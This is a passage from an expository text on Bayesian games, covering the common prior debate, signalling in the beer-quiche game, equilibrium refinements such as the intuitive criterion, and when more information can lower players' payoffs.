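Hellman and Levy (2017) show in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states* that if the structure of common knowledge fails a condition called smoothness, some beliefs and payoffs produce a game without a Bayesian equilibrium.

### Looking for missing information

An inconsistency may also mean that the modeller has left out something a player observed. Harsanyi called such inconsistencies "spurious" and proposed adding the missing information to the players' types.

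Suppose that player 1, when of type a, receives a report on player 2's type that is right two times in three. If all four pairs are equally likely, the full prior is:

| | Player 2 is c | Player 2 is d |
|---|---|---|
| **a, report names c** | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| **a, report names d** | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| **b** | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A player of type a whose report names c assigns c probability (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3. Types b, c and d still have beliefs of 1/2. Someone who met this player and overlooked the report would find the same inconsistent beliefs as in the product test, although they all come from one prior. With the report included, the four-step conversion works and all its results hold.

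Adding a report changes the game, however. Without a report, type a never pays in the alarm game. With one, type a still refuses to pay if the report names c, but pays if it names d, because the probability of c is then only 1/3. If it is common knowledge that type a always assigns c probability 2/3, adding a report would misrepresent what the players believe about one another.

Beliefs of this kind are hard to rule out by questioning the players. For any finite model in which all players' priors allow the same states, and any finite level, there is a model with a common prior that has the same beliefs up to that level. Matching such a model through the first ten levels of beliefs about beliefs therefore does not show that the players share a prior, and no finite number of levels can show that they do not.

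### What Mertens and Zamir proved

The hierarchy of beliefs that Harsanyi wanted to avoid has infinitely many levels, so it is not obvious that a type can contain all of it. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that it can in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985).

In their version, first-order beliefs cover all the unknown facts that affect payoffs, and each higher level is a joint distribution over those facts and the other players' lower-level beliefs. The levels are coherent if they agree wherever they overlap. For example, a player whose first-order belief assigns probability 0.3 to rain must assign it the same probability in the second-order belief. Mertens and Zamir also required coherence to be common belief among the players.

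Under mild technical conditions, the levels of a coherent hierarchy together determine exactly one distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' complete hierarchies, and each such distribution corresponds to exactly one hierarchy. A hierarchy can therefore serve as a type, since it determines a belief about the facts and the other players' types. The set of all these hierarchies is the universal type space, and the types of any smaller model can be mapped into it without changing their beliefs.

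This justifies Harsanyi's use of types but does not provide a common prior. The theorem gives each type a belief about the other players' types, but it does not assign a probability to the type itself. Coherence is a condition on the levels of one player's beliefs, while the product test compares the beliefs of different players. All the types in the inconsistent example are coherent. For instance, type a assigns probability 2/3 to type c and is certain that player 2 assigns probability 1/2 to type a, and it belongs to the universal type space.

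The universal type space does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Kojevnikov and Song cite a game that Friedenberg and Meier constructed on this space in 2017, which has finitely many actions but no Bayesian equilibrium.

### The case for a common prior

Harsanyi argued in Part III that game theorists should use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to, although he extended his theory to inconsistent games. He reasoned that differences in belief should come from differences in information. Aumann defended this view in 1987, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

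The common prior assumption makes models more informative. If a modeller may give any player any prior, an unusual prior can explain almost any choice. With a common prior, a difference in beliefs has to come from something a player observed, and the modeller must specify what it was and who else knew about it.

Aumann also proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event E probability q, and let F be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Ann then gives E probability q in each of her cells inside F. The prior probability of E given F is an average over those cells, so it is also q. If Ben's probability for E is common knowledge too, it equals the prior probability of E given F by the same argument. Because Ann and Ben share a prior, their probabilities for E are equal.

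Defenders can take this to mean that a known disagreement should make both people reconsider, because each opinion is evidence of what its holder has seen. Critics can point to people who know each other's opinions and still disagree, and conclude that these people have no common prior. The theorem is compatible with both views because it assumes a common prior without showing that people have one.

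*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* argues for a common prior without assuming that players have equal information. Players who accept the bet with payments of 6, −9, 8 and −7 would still accept it if a bookmaker charged each of them 0.4, since every type expects to gain at least 0.5. The bookmaker would make 0.8 whatever happened. The statistician Bruno de Finetti required that one person's probabilities allow no such sure profit, and the paper extends this requirement to a group whose members learn one another's probabilities and payoffs from the gambles they accept. The extended requirement implies a common prior, but the resulting solution weakens the statistical independence between players that Nash equilibrium requires.

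### The case against it

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. Much of economics relies on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives both from one person's preferences. The theory doesn't require two people to have the same probabilities, any more than it requires them to have the same tastes.

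The argument from bets answers part of this objection, since it gives people a reason to avoid certain combinations of beliefs. But it works only if they can bet, and their bets reveal less about their beliefs than they seem to. Risk-averse players would eventually stop raising their stakes, because extra money is worth less to them in states where they have already won a lot. They could then refuse every further small bet while still disagreeing about the probabilities. Their choices depend on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of extra money in that state, which is also why Kojevnikov and Song can replace a difference in beliefs with a difference in payoffs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) also discusses whether risk aversion could reconcile beliefs that have no common prior.

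Gul raises a more basic objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. If types stand for hierarchies of beliefs, the prior stage has no meaning. The alternative is to treat the prior as a belief the players really held, which Gul calls "distinctively non-Bayesian". In Aumann's 1987 model, a state also specifies what every player does, so the prior includes a player's beliefs about their own actions. Gul also objects to this, because a player normally chooses an action instead of assigning it a probability.

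The Ohio State notes add that even if all differences in belief ultimately come from information, a modeller might have to go back to before the players' genes were fixed to find a moment when they agreed. Nobody could write down that model, so different priors may be the better choice in the models people actually use.

Hellman and Pintér distinguish whether beliefs are consistent from whether a prior exists. In two of their examples, Anne and Ben have infinitely many states, arranged in rows and numbered from 0. Anne recognises state 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while Ben cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. If both give equal probabilities to the states they cannot tell apart, they can agree that Ben pays Anne 1 at every even state of one row and she pays him 1 at every odd state. Anne expects to gain at state 0 and to break even at every other state, and Ben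 always expects to break even, so the bet is acceptable.

In the other example, Anne gives the lower number probability 2/3 in some of her pairs. Both players would stay willing to bet only if the stakes kept doubling along the row, so no bet with bounded stakes is acceptable. Both examples have the same unique common prior, so the prior alone does not determine whether an acceptable bet exists. Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs". This term keeps the behavioural content of the assumption that Aumann defended, but drops the prior stage that Gul rejected.

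Another defence of the common prior is that games are too hard to analyse without one. Kojevnikov and Song's change of payoffs weakens this defence, because it lets standard methods apply to many games with inconsistent beliefs. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the claim that "anything can happen" once the assumption is relaxed.

Giving up the common prior does not remove the need for common knowledge. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), players start with different priors about how types are distributed and update them as Bayesian learners. The model assumes that these priors and the players' attitudes to risk are common knowledge, to avoid a further hierarchy of beliefs. Each player must then know exactly how everyone else's prior differs from their own, which may be as hard to justify as a common prior.

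## Beliefs at information sets when moves are sequential

The four-step conversion gives each type a single information set because nobody sees another player's move. If player 1 instead acts first, and player 2 sees the action but not nature's move, only step 3 has to change. When player 2 moves, the list O₂(h) consists of player 2's type t₂ and player 1's action a, so player 2 has one information set for each pair (t₂, a). The information set for (t₂, a) contains every history (ω, a) in which τ₂(ω) = t₂. Player 2 therefore has |T₂| × |A₁| information sets instead of |T₂|.

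With simultaneous moves, player 2's belief about the state is the posterior on a cell, which depends only on the prior. Here player 1's action can also be evidence, because player 1 may know something about the state and act on it. Let σ₁(a | t₁) be the probability that type t₁ of player 1 chooses a. Bayes's rule then gives the history (ω, a) the probability

μ(ω | t₂, a) = p(ω) σ₁(a | τ₁(ω)) / Σ p(ω′) σ₁(a | τ₁(ω′)),

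where the sum runs over the states ω′ in the cell τ₂⁻¹(t₂). This is the formula for a noisy sensor, with player 1's strategy in place of the sensor's error rates. Because that strategy is part of the solution, a modeller can draw the information sets before solving the game but cannot yet calculate the beliefs.

In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose player 1 holds the Queen and initially believes that player 2 is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1's information set still contains the same two deals. But player 2 always bets with the King and bets with the Jack only one time in three, so the probability of a Jack falls to (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4. At that probability, player 1 expects to lose 1 by betting and is sure to lose 1 by passing, so either is a best reply.

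### Beer or quiche

In a signalling game, an informed player acts first, and a second player responds after seeing only that action. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives examples ranging from warranties on used cars to the antlers of deer. The best-known theoretical example comes from *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, 1987).

Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and knows which. Player 1 chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and player 2 sees the breakfast and decides whether to fight a duel. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to player 1, and avoiding a duel is worth 2. Player 2 gets 1 for duelling a weak player or not duelling a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

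```
1, 0  duel \                                           / duel  0, 0
            P2 --- beer --- P1 strong --- quiche --- P2
3, 1  not  / :                  |                    : \ not   2, 1
             :              0.9 |                    :
             :               nature                  :
             :              0.1 |                    :
0, 1  duel \ :                  |                    : / duel  1, 1
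            P2 --- beer ---  P1 weak  --- quiche --- P2
2, 0  not  /                                           \ not   3, 0
```

Play starts in the middle. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair. The dotted lines mark player 2's two information sets, one for each breakfast.

### The two pooling equilibria

Let μ be the probability that player 2 gives to player 1 being weak. Player 2 expects μ from duelling and 1 − μ from refraining, so player 2 duels if μ is above 1/2, refrains if it is below 1/2, and may do either at 1/2. The value of μ after each breakfast depends on player 1's strategy:

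| Strong type | Weak type | μ after beer | μ after quiche |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer | quiche | 0 | 1 |
| quiche | beer | 1 | 0 |
| beer | beer | 0.1 | undefined |
| quiche | quiche | undefined | 0.1 |

The first two rows are not equilibria. In the first, player 2 duels only after quiche, so the weak type gets 1 but would get 2 by drinking beer. In the second, player 2 duels only after beer, so the weak type gets 0 but would get 3 by eating quiche.

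The last two rows can be equilibria. Game theorists call them pooling equilibria because all types take the same action.

- **Both types drink beer.** Player 2 does not duel, so the strong type gets 3 and the weak type 2. If player 2 would duel with probability d after quiche, the weak type would get 3 − 2d by switching. The weak type therefore keeps to beer if d is at least 1/2.
- **Both types eat quiche.** Player 2 does not duel, so the weak type gets 3 and the strong type 2. The strong type would get 3 − 2d by switching to beer, where d is now the probability of a duel after beer. Again, d must be at least 1/2.

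*Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) gives the same bound for the quiche equilibrium. Player 2 is willing to duel that often after the unused breakfast only if μ is at least 1/2 at that information set.

Letting player 1 randomise adds no equilibria. The weak type is indifferent only if quiche raises the probability of a duel by exactly 1/2, and the strong type then strictly prefers beer. Only weak players would then choose quiche, so player 2 would always duel after quiche and would have to duel half the time after beer. But at most one beer drinker in ten is weak, so player 2 would not duel after beer. The strong type is indifferent only if beer raises the probability of a duel by 1/2, and the weak type then strictly prefers quiche. Only strong players would then choose beer, so player 2 would not duel after beer, and beer could not make a duel more likely.

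### Why subgame perfection rules out nothing

In the quiche equilibrium, the strong type gives up beer to avoid a duel, so the duel never takes place. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium excludes many empty threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame starts at a decision point that is alone in its information set and contains everything that can follow that point. If it contains one point of an information set, it must contain all of them. Otherwise, a player in the subgame would know more than that player knows in the full game.

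No subgame can start just after nature chooses "strong", because it would contain (strong, beer) but not (weak, beer), and player 2's information set after beer contains both. The same problem arises after "weak". Nor can a subgame start at any of player 2's four decision points, since each shares its information set with another. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including both pooling equilibria.

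Now suppose a herald announces player 1's strength to both players before breakfast. The moves and payoffs stay the same, but the dotted lines disappear, and each of the six decision points starts a subgame. Player 2 duels a weak player and spares a strong one, whatever player 1 has for breakfast. The strong type therefore drinks beer and gets 3, while the weak type eats quiche and gets 1. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

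Even with the herald, there is a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 threatens to duel a strong player who drinks beer, and the strong type eats quiche to avoid the duel. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because duelling at (strong, beer) is a mistake. Without the herald, player 2 cannot tell that point from (weak, beer), where duelling is right.

A subgame can start immediately after nature chooses ω only if every player who moves later can tell ω from all the other states. Then {ω} is a cell of each of these players' partitions, and ω is common knowledge among them whenever it occurs. If Ann and Ben each had a decision to make after learning about their train, a subgame could start after "cancelled" but not after "on time", which Ben cannot tell from "slightly late". A subgame can also start later in the tree if the course of play reveals the state to everyone.

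### Sequential equilibrium

Since player 2 has to choose one reply for a whole information set, judging that reply requires a belief over the points in it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made such beliefs part of the solution. An assessment is a pair (σ, μ), in which σ gives every player a behaviour strategy and μ gives a probability distribution over the points of every information set. It is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

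1. **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy from there on maximises their expected payoff, given μ and the other players' strategies.
2. **Consistency.** The assessment is the limit of a sequence of assessments (σⁿ, μⁿ) in which every action has positive probability and μⁿ follows from σⁿ by Bayes's rule.

Sequential rationality also applies at information sets reached with probability zero, so it excludes threats that no belief could justify. Suppose player 2 could also burn down the inn, leaving both players with −10. A plan to do so after beer would make the strong type choose quiche, and the strategies would be a Nash equilibrium. But burning down the inn is the worst choice whatever player 2 believes, so the plan cannot be part of a sequential equilibrium. A plan to duel after beer, with which player 2 "threatens with beliefs" in Kreps and Sobel's phrase,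 can be part of one because duelling is the best choice if the beer drinker is weak.

Consistency limits the beliefs themselves. In the quiche equilibrium, neither type drinks beer, so Bayes's rule gives 0/0 for μ after beer. Suppose that the strong type orders beer by mistake with a tiny probability ε, and the weak type with probability kε. Then

μ = 0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9),

however small ε is. Different values of k give every probability between 0 and 1, and the two extremes come from making one type's mistakes far rarer than the other's, such as ε² against ε. Consistency therefore allows any belief after an unused breakfast, and both pooling equilibria are sequential.

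The quiche equilibrium holds only if μ is at least 1/2, which requires k to be at least 9. Player 2 must therefore think that the weak type, who dislikes beer, is at least nine times as likely as the strong type to order it by mistake.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequentially rational assessment, but it replaces the sequence of mistakes with direct rules for updating beliefs. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, explains that practitioners prefer it because the sequences can be cumbersome to construct and because sequential equilibrium is undefined in games with infinitely many actions.

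Authors disagree on the rules for these beliefs, and Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous". The weakest version requires Bayes's rule only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability, and allows any beliefs elsewhere. Stricter versions also limit beliefs at those other sets. In a signalling game, even the weakest version gives the same equilibria as Kreps and Wilson's definition, because any belief after an unused action is consistent in their sense.

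The definitions differ if player 1 has not seen nature's move and so doesn't know their own strength. The weakest version allows player 2 to treat an unexpected beer as proof of weakness. Player 1 then eats quiche, because it gives an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, while beer followed by a duel gives only 0.9.

Consistency excludes this belief. Player 1 now has a single information set, so a mistaken order is equally likely in both states. Therefore k = 1, and μ = 0.1 after either breakfast. Player 2 never duels, and player 1 drinks beer for an expected payoff of 2.9. Game theorists call this principle "no signaling what you don't know". Watson finds the same problem in models where player 1 designs a test of a state that neither player has seen. The weak definition allows player 2 to treat an unexpected choice of test as evidence about the state. Watson proposes an independent-updating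 rule that prevents this without using sequences.

Consistency is hard to interpret. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that a consistent belief at an unreached information set cannot always be derived from a single set of strategies that the players might have been following instead. Kreps and Wilson had thought it always could.

### The intuitive criterion

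To choose between beer and quiche, Cho and Kreps restricted beliefs further. Their intuitive criterion tests an equilibrium by considering an action that no type uses:

1. Rule out every type that gets more in the equilibrium than it could get from the unused action, even if player 2 responded in the way that type would like best. Only replies that are optimal for some belief count.
2. Suppose player 2 believes that the action came from one of the remaining types. If one of these types is then sure to gain by taking it, the equilibrium fails.

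| | Quiche equilibrium | Beer equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Unused breakfast | beer | quiche |
| Strong type's payoff, and best possible after switching | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Weak type's payoff, and best possible after switching | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Type that remains | strong | weak |
| Player 2's reply | no duel | duel |
| Remaining type's payoff from switching | 3 | 1 |
| Result | fails | passes |

In the quiche equilibrium, the weak type gets 3, more than it could get from beer, so player 2 should conclude that a beer drinker is strong. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describes this idea as an implicit speech by the deviating player. A strong player could say, in effect, "I am drinking beer, and you should believe that I am strong, because a weak player would have no reason to do this."

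The criterion is still a standard tool. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) applies it to a model of borrowing, where it eliminates an equilibrium in which one type of borrower repays and another defaults, and selects one in which every type offers the same interest rate. The criterion is often too weak when there are three or more types, so economists then use stricter tests such as D1. D1 rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the unused action whenever the first type would be no worse off.

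### Stiglitz's objection

Joseph Stiglitz objected that the criterion changes the belief after the unused action but not the belief after the usual action. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Michael Spence's model of education. A worker's productivity is 2 or 1, and employers pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect after seeing the worker's education. An amount m of education costs a high-productivity worker m/2 and a low-productivity worker m, and it does not affect productivity.

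Suppose that one worker in ten has low productivity. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.9. The criterion rules out this equilibrium. With 0.15 units of education and a wage of 2, a low-productivity worker would be left with 1.85, less than 1.9, while a high-productivity worker would be left with 1.925. Employers should therefore conclude that anyone with 0.15 units has high productivity, so high-productivity workers should get the education.

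If high-productivity workers get 0.15 units of education, a worker without education must have low productivity and will earn only 1. Low-productivity workers will then want the 0.15 units too. Once both types have them, the wage falls back to 1.9, and high-productivity workers are left with 1.825, less than the 1.9 they would have had if neither type had got any education.

In the outcome that passes the criterion, high-productivity workers get a full unit of education. They end up with 1.5 and the others with 1, so everyone is worse off than if no one got any education. The criterion selects this outcome no matter how rare low-productivity workers are. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing feature of such results, and Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

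The same reasoning does not undermine the choice of beer. If strong players switch to beer, quiche reveals weakness and leads to a duel, so weak players also switch, to get 2 instead of 1. Only one beer drinker in ten is then weak, so Player 2 still has no reason to duel, and strong players keep their payoff of 3.

One response to Stiglitz is to compare whole equilibria. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993), by George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite, proposes that player 2 should interpret an unused action as an attempt to move to another equilibrium in which players use it, provided that the types who use it there would benefit. This favours the equilibrium with no education when low-productivity workers are rare. It does not select between the beer and quiche equilibria, because moving from either one to the other makes one type worse off.

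Zeng's own criterion also depends on whether the reluctant types would follow once the others had moved. Weak players would follow strong ones to beer, but strong players would not follow weak ones to quiche, so the criterion selects beer. In the education model, it selects no education if at most half the workers have low productivity, and separation otherwise.

### The case for selecting beer

Kreps and Sobel defend the intuitive criterion with a result about strategic stability, a concept introduced by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Roughly, an outcome is stable if the game still has an equilibrium close to that outcome whatever small mistakes the players are forced to make. In finite signalling games, for almost all payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion has an unstable outcome.

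The breakfast game shows why. Suppose both types sometimes order the wrong breakfast, with the same tiny probability. Near the quiche equilibrium, μ after beer is then 0.1, and weak players drink beer only by mistake. Player 2 therefore does not duel after beer, and strong players switch to it. The beer equilibrium survives such mistakes because a few weak players can eat quiche on purpose until μ after quiche reaches 1/2. Player 2 can then duel half the time after quiche, which leaves weak players indifferent between beer and quiche. The result applies only "in spirit" to models with a continuum of actions, such as the education example.

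Learning offers another defence of the intuitive criterion. Clark and Fudenberg's *Justified Communication Equilibrium* models large populations in which players meet repeatedly and can make the speeches that Cho and Kreps only imagined. Player 2 learns from experience how to interpret these speeches, so the argument no longer depends on a hypothetical deviation. If those in player 2's role are initially trusting and those in player 1's role are much more experienced, every stable outcome passes the intuitive criterion's test. But such an outcome need not be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because different people in player 2's role may hold different beliefs about an action they have never seen.

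*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) assumes much less rationality. Its players don't even need to know one another's payoffs, but in the long run the population rarely settles on everyone choosing quiche.

Wolitzky also draws an argument from a model by Tommaso Denti in which player 2 pays to observe the breakfast, and pays less to observe it less precisely. In the quiche equilibrium, player 2 would pay to watch for a beer that nobody orders. Player 2 would do better to stop watching, but then strong players could safely drink beer. The beer equilibrium has the same weakness if nobody ever eats quiche. So when the cost is small, strong players always drink beer and weak players occasionally eat quiche, just often enough to make watching worthwhile. As the cost approaches zero, so does the probability that a weak player eats quiche.

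## When players observe more or less

One can measure the value of an observation by changing only the observation function while holding nature's move and the payoffs fixed. For someone who decides alone, a finer partition never lowers the best expected payoff. In a game, a finer partition can lower the payoff of the player who sees more, and sometimes the payoffs of all players.

### One decision-maker

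Suppose someone learns which cell of a partition P contains the state, then chooses an action. For an action a and a set of states C, let

W(a, C) = Σ p(ω) u(a, ω),

where the sum runs over the states in C. This is the contribution to the expected payoff if the person takes action a throughout C. Since the person can choose separately in each cell, the best plan is worth

V(P) = Σ maxₐ W(a, C),

where the sum runs over the cells of P.

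Splitting one cell C into C₁ and C₂ lets the person choose the best action for each part. If a* was the best action in C, that cell contributed W(a*, C₁) + W(a*, C₂) before the split. Neither part now contributes less than it did under a*, so the total cannot fall, and it rises unless some action is best in both parts. Any refinement of a finite partition is a series of such splits, so no refinement lowers V.

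Suppose a player wins a prize of 1 for naming the number rolled on a fair die. The player can name one number per cell, and each number is right one time in six, so V is the number of cells divided by 6. It is 1/6 with no observation, 2/6 for Ann, who hears "odd" or "even", and 4/6 for Ben, who also learns whether the number is above 3. If the prize is for naming odd or even, Ann already wins every time, so Ben's extra information doesn't help him. Carl, who learns only whether the number is above 3, does worse than Ann in that contest but better than her if the prize is for saying whether the number is above 3.

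Leonard Savage gave a shorter argument, that a person is always "free to ignore the observation", which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Wheeler objects that the argument can fail for people who do not have a single probability for every event. He would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would not sell it for less than 90, so his probability of a German win is in effect a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

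Suppose such a person can pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The expected gain is 10. Before the purchase, someone who knows both results offers to say whether they match, where heads matches a German win and tails matches a failure to win. After "they match", the probability of heads equals the probability of a German win, so it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. After "they don't match", it has the same range. A person who judges actions by their worst expected payoff now values the ticket at 10 and refuses it whatever the report, so they would have done better not to listen. They are free to ignore the report, but once they have heard it they no longer want to. This cannot happen with a single prior, because the best plan before the observation is also best after it.

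### Noisy observations

The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison to observations with errors. If a clerk passes on reports from the sensor that is right about a cracked pipe 80% of the time, but reverses one in four at random, the clerk's reports are right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Anyone with the original reports can imitate the clerk by reversing one in four at random, so the originals are at least as good for any decision.

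Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, state Blackwell's result with matrices. Let Π have a row for each state and a column for each observation, with each entry giving the probability of that observation in that state. An observation with matrix Π is at least as good as one with matrix Π′ in every decision problem exactly when

Π′ = ΠB

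for some matrix B whose entries are not negative and whose rows each add up to 1. B describes the clerk. In the example, its rows are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

A separately built sensor that is right 65% of the time has the same matrix as the clerk's reports, so it is also worse than the 80% sensor. But neither sensor's partition refines the other's, because neither report determines the other. Green and Stokey show that a modeller can always restore the refinement by using a different set of states. Each new state lists the condition of the pipe, the sensor's report and the clerk's report. An engineer who sees both reports then has a finer partition than one who sees only the clerk's, although the first engineer learns nothing more about the pipe from the clerk's report than from the sensor's alone. The argument about splitting cells therefore also covers noisy observations.

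Many pairs of observations have no such ranking. Suppose pipes are equally likely to be cracked or sound. Sensor X detects every crack but also reports a crack in half of all sound pipes, while sensor Y never raises a false alarm but misses half of all cracks. The better one depends on which mistake is more expensive:

| Cost of keeping a cracked pipe | Cost of replacing a sound pipe | Expected cost with X | Expected cost with Y |
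|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz rejected any single number as a measure of information because it would rank every pair of information structures, including pairs in which neither is more informative than the other.

### Osborne's example

In a game devised by Osborne, two states are equally likely and player 1 never sees which has occurred. Player 1 chooses T or B while player 2 chooses L, M or R. Let e be a number strictly between 0 and 1/2. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

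| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, T** | 1, 2e | 1, 0 | 1, 3e |
| **State 1, B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **State 2, T** | 1, 2e | 1, 3e | 1, 0 |
| **State 2, B** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 does not see the state, M and R each give player 2 an average payoff of 1.5e against T and 1.5 against B. L gives 2e and 2, so player 2 chooses L. Player 1 then prefers B, and both players get 2.

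If player 2 sees the state, and player 1 knows this, player 2 chooses R in state 1 and M in state 2, because these are the best actions whatever player 1 does. B would now give player 1 nothing, so player 1 chooses T and gets 1. Player 2 gets 3e, which is less than 1.5, and both players are worse off than when player 2 does not see the state. *Bayesian Games* (Debraj Ray, 2006) gives a variant with larger payoffs, in which the observation reduces the payoffs from 4 each to 1 and 3.

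The proof for one decision-maker does not apply to games because it keeps u(a, ω) fixed. In a game, a player's payoff also depends on the other player's strategy, which may change when the observation function does. If player 1 had kept choosing B, the observation would have raised player 2's payoff from 2 to 3.

One can separate the two effects by letting player 2 see the state with probability r. Player 1 knows r but not whether player 2 has seen the state. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2(1 − r) from B and 1 from T, so player 1 chooses B if r is below 1/2 and T if r is above 1/2.

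| Probability r | Player 1's choice | Player 2's payoff without the observation | Player 2's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | B | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1/2 | T | 2e | 3e |

For any given r, player 2 does better with the observation. The loss arises because player 1 chooses differently, and that choice depends on what player 1 believes about player 2's information rather than on what player 2 has seen.

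Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information are misleading because they compare the equilibria of two different games. He places both situations inside one larger game and shows that a player cannot be worse off when only that player's information becomes finer. Comparing payoffs within a row of the table follows this approach. But player 2 may also have to choose whether to let player 1 know about the observation, a choice Neyman sets aside. If player 1 can watch player 2 decide whether to look at the state, player 2 should choose not to look.

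Player 2's problem remains even if player 2 can look without player 1 noticing. Looking raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 if player 1 chooses B, and from 2e to 3e if player 1 chooses T, so player 2 always looks. Player 1 expects this and chooses T, so player 2 would be better off without the opportunity to look.

### Trade, insurance and shared interests

The same problem can prevent trade. In one of Ray's examples, a company is worth x to its owner, where x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a buyer could make it worth λx. Suppose λ = 1.5. If the owner knows x, the owner accepts a bid y only when x is below y. The company is then worth y/2 on average to the owner and 0.75y to the buyer, who pays y. The buyer expects to lose money on any positive bid, so no sale takes place, even though every sale would create value. If the owner did not know x either, a price between 0.5 and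 0.75 would suit both sides. Wheeler makes the same point about George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers fear that the seller knows about a defect. Warranties can restore trade, and so could keeping dealers from knowing more than their customers.

Information can do harm even when everyone receives it, as Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971. Suppose one of two farmers will lose a crop and each is equally likely to be the victim. If both dislike risk, they will agree to share the surviving harvest. But if a public forecast reveals the victim before they sign, the other farmer has no reason to share.

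Such losses cannot occur in two-player zero-sum games, where a player's equilibrium payoff is the highest expected payoff that the player can guarantee. A finer partition keeps all the player's old strategies available and gives the opponent no new ones, so this guaranteed payoff cannot fall. *Positive value of information in games* identifies another class of games where this holds, in which the finer information makes one combination of payoffs best for every player. That combination is an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more.

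However, shared interests do not ensure that players use what they know. In the game with three medical experts, all want the patient to get the right treatment, and the majority decides. Osborne and Rubinstein show that it is an equilibrium for all three to report honestly. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to recommend the same treatment whatever they find, because no single vote can then change the outcome. In that equilibrium, the patient gets the right treatment only half the time.

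Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proposed a ranking for games that does not depend on payoffs. They consider every outcome that could arise if the players also made observations that the modeller has not specified. *Value of information in noncooperative games* explains that giving the players more information to begin with always shrinks this set. The extra information does not necessarily make anyone better off.

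### Knowing the facts but not the other player

In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) compare two players with different information in the same game, rather than changing one player's information. Each player decides whether to invest in a project of quality θ, which is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 otherwise, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. Player 1 knows θ, but Player 2 sees only a signal, which is bad when θ is −1, good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75.

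Player 1 invests at quality 2 and not at −1, whatever player 2 does. This is enough to make player 2 follow the signal. At 0.75, player 1 expects player 2 to invest half the time, so player 1 invests, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. Player 2 averages 0.375 at that quality, because player 2 follows the signal and stays out half the time, while player 1 invests alone. Over all three qualities, the expected payoff is 0.75 for player 1 and about 0.79 for player 2.

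The partitions show what the better-informed player lacks. A full state must include the signal as well as θ:

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | {(−1, bad)}, {(0.75, bad), (0.75, good)}, {(2, good)} |
| Player 2 | {(−1, bad), (0.75, bad)}, {(0.75, good), (2, good)} |

Neither partition refines the other. Player 1 knows everything about the project but cannot tell what player 2 has seen.

### The electronic mail game

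Overlapping cells like these can prevent cooperation even when both players know all the facts that affect their payoffs. The best-known example is Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which is based on the problem of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by unreliable messengers. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes give a version with an attack.

Conditions for an attack are good or bad with equal probability, and only player 1 observes them. If conditions are good and both players attack, each gets M. A player who attacks alone or in bad conditions loses L, where L > M > 0. A player who does not attack gets 0.

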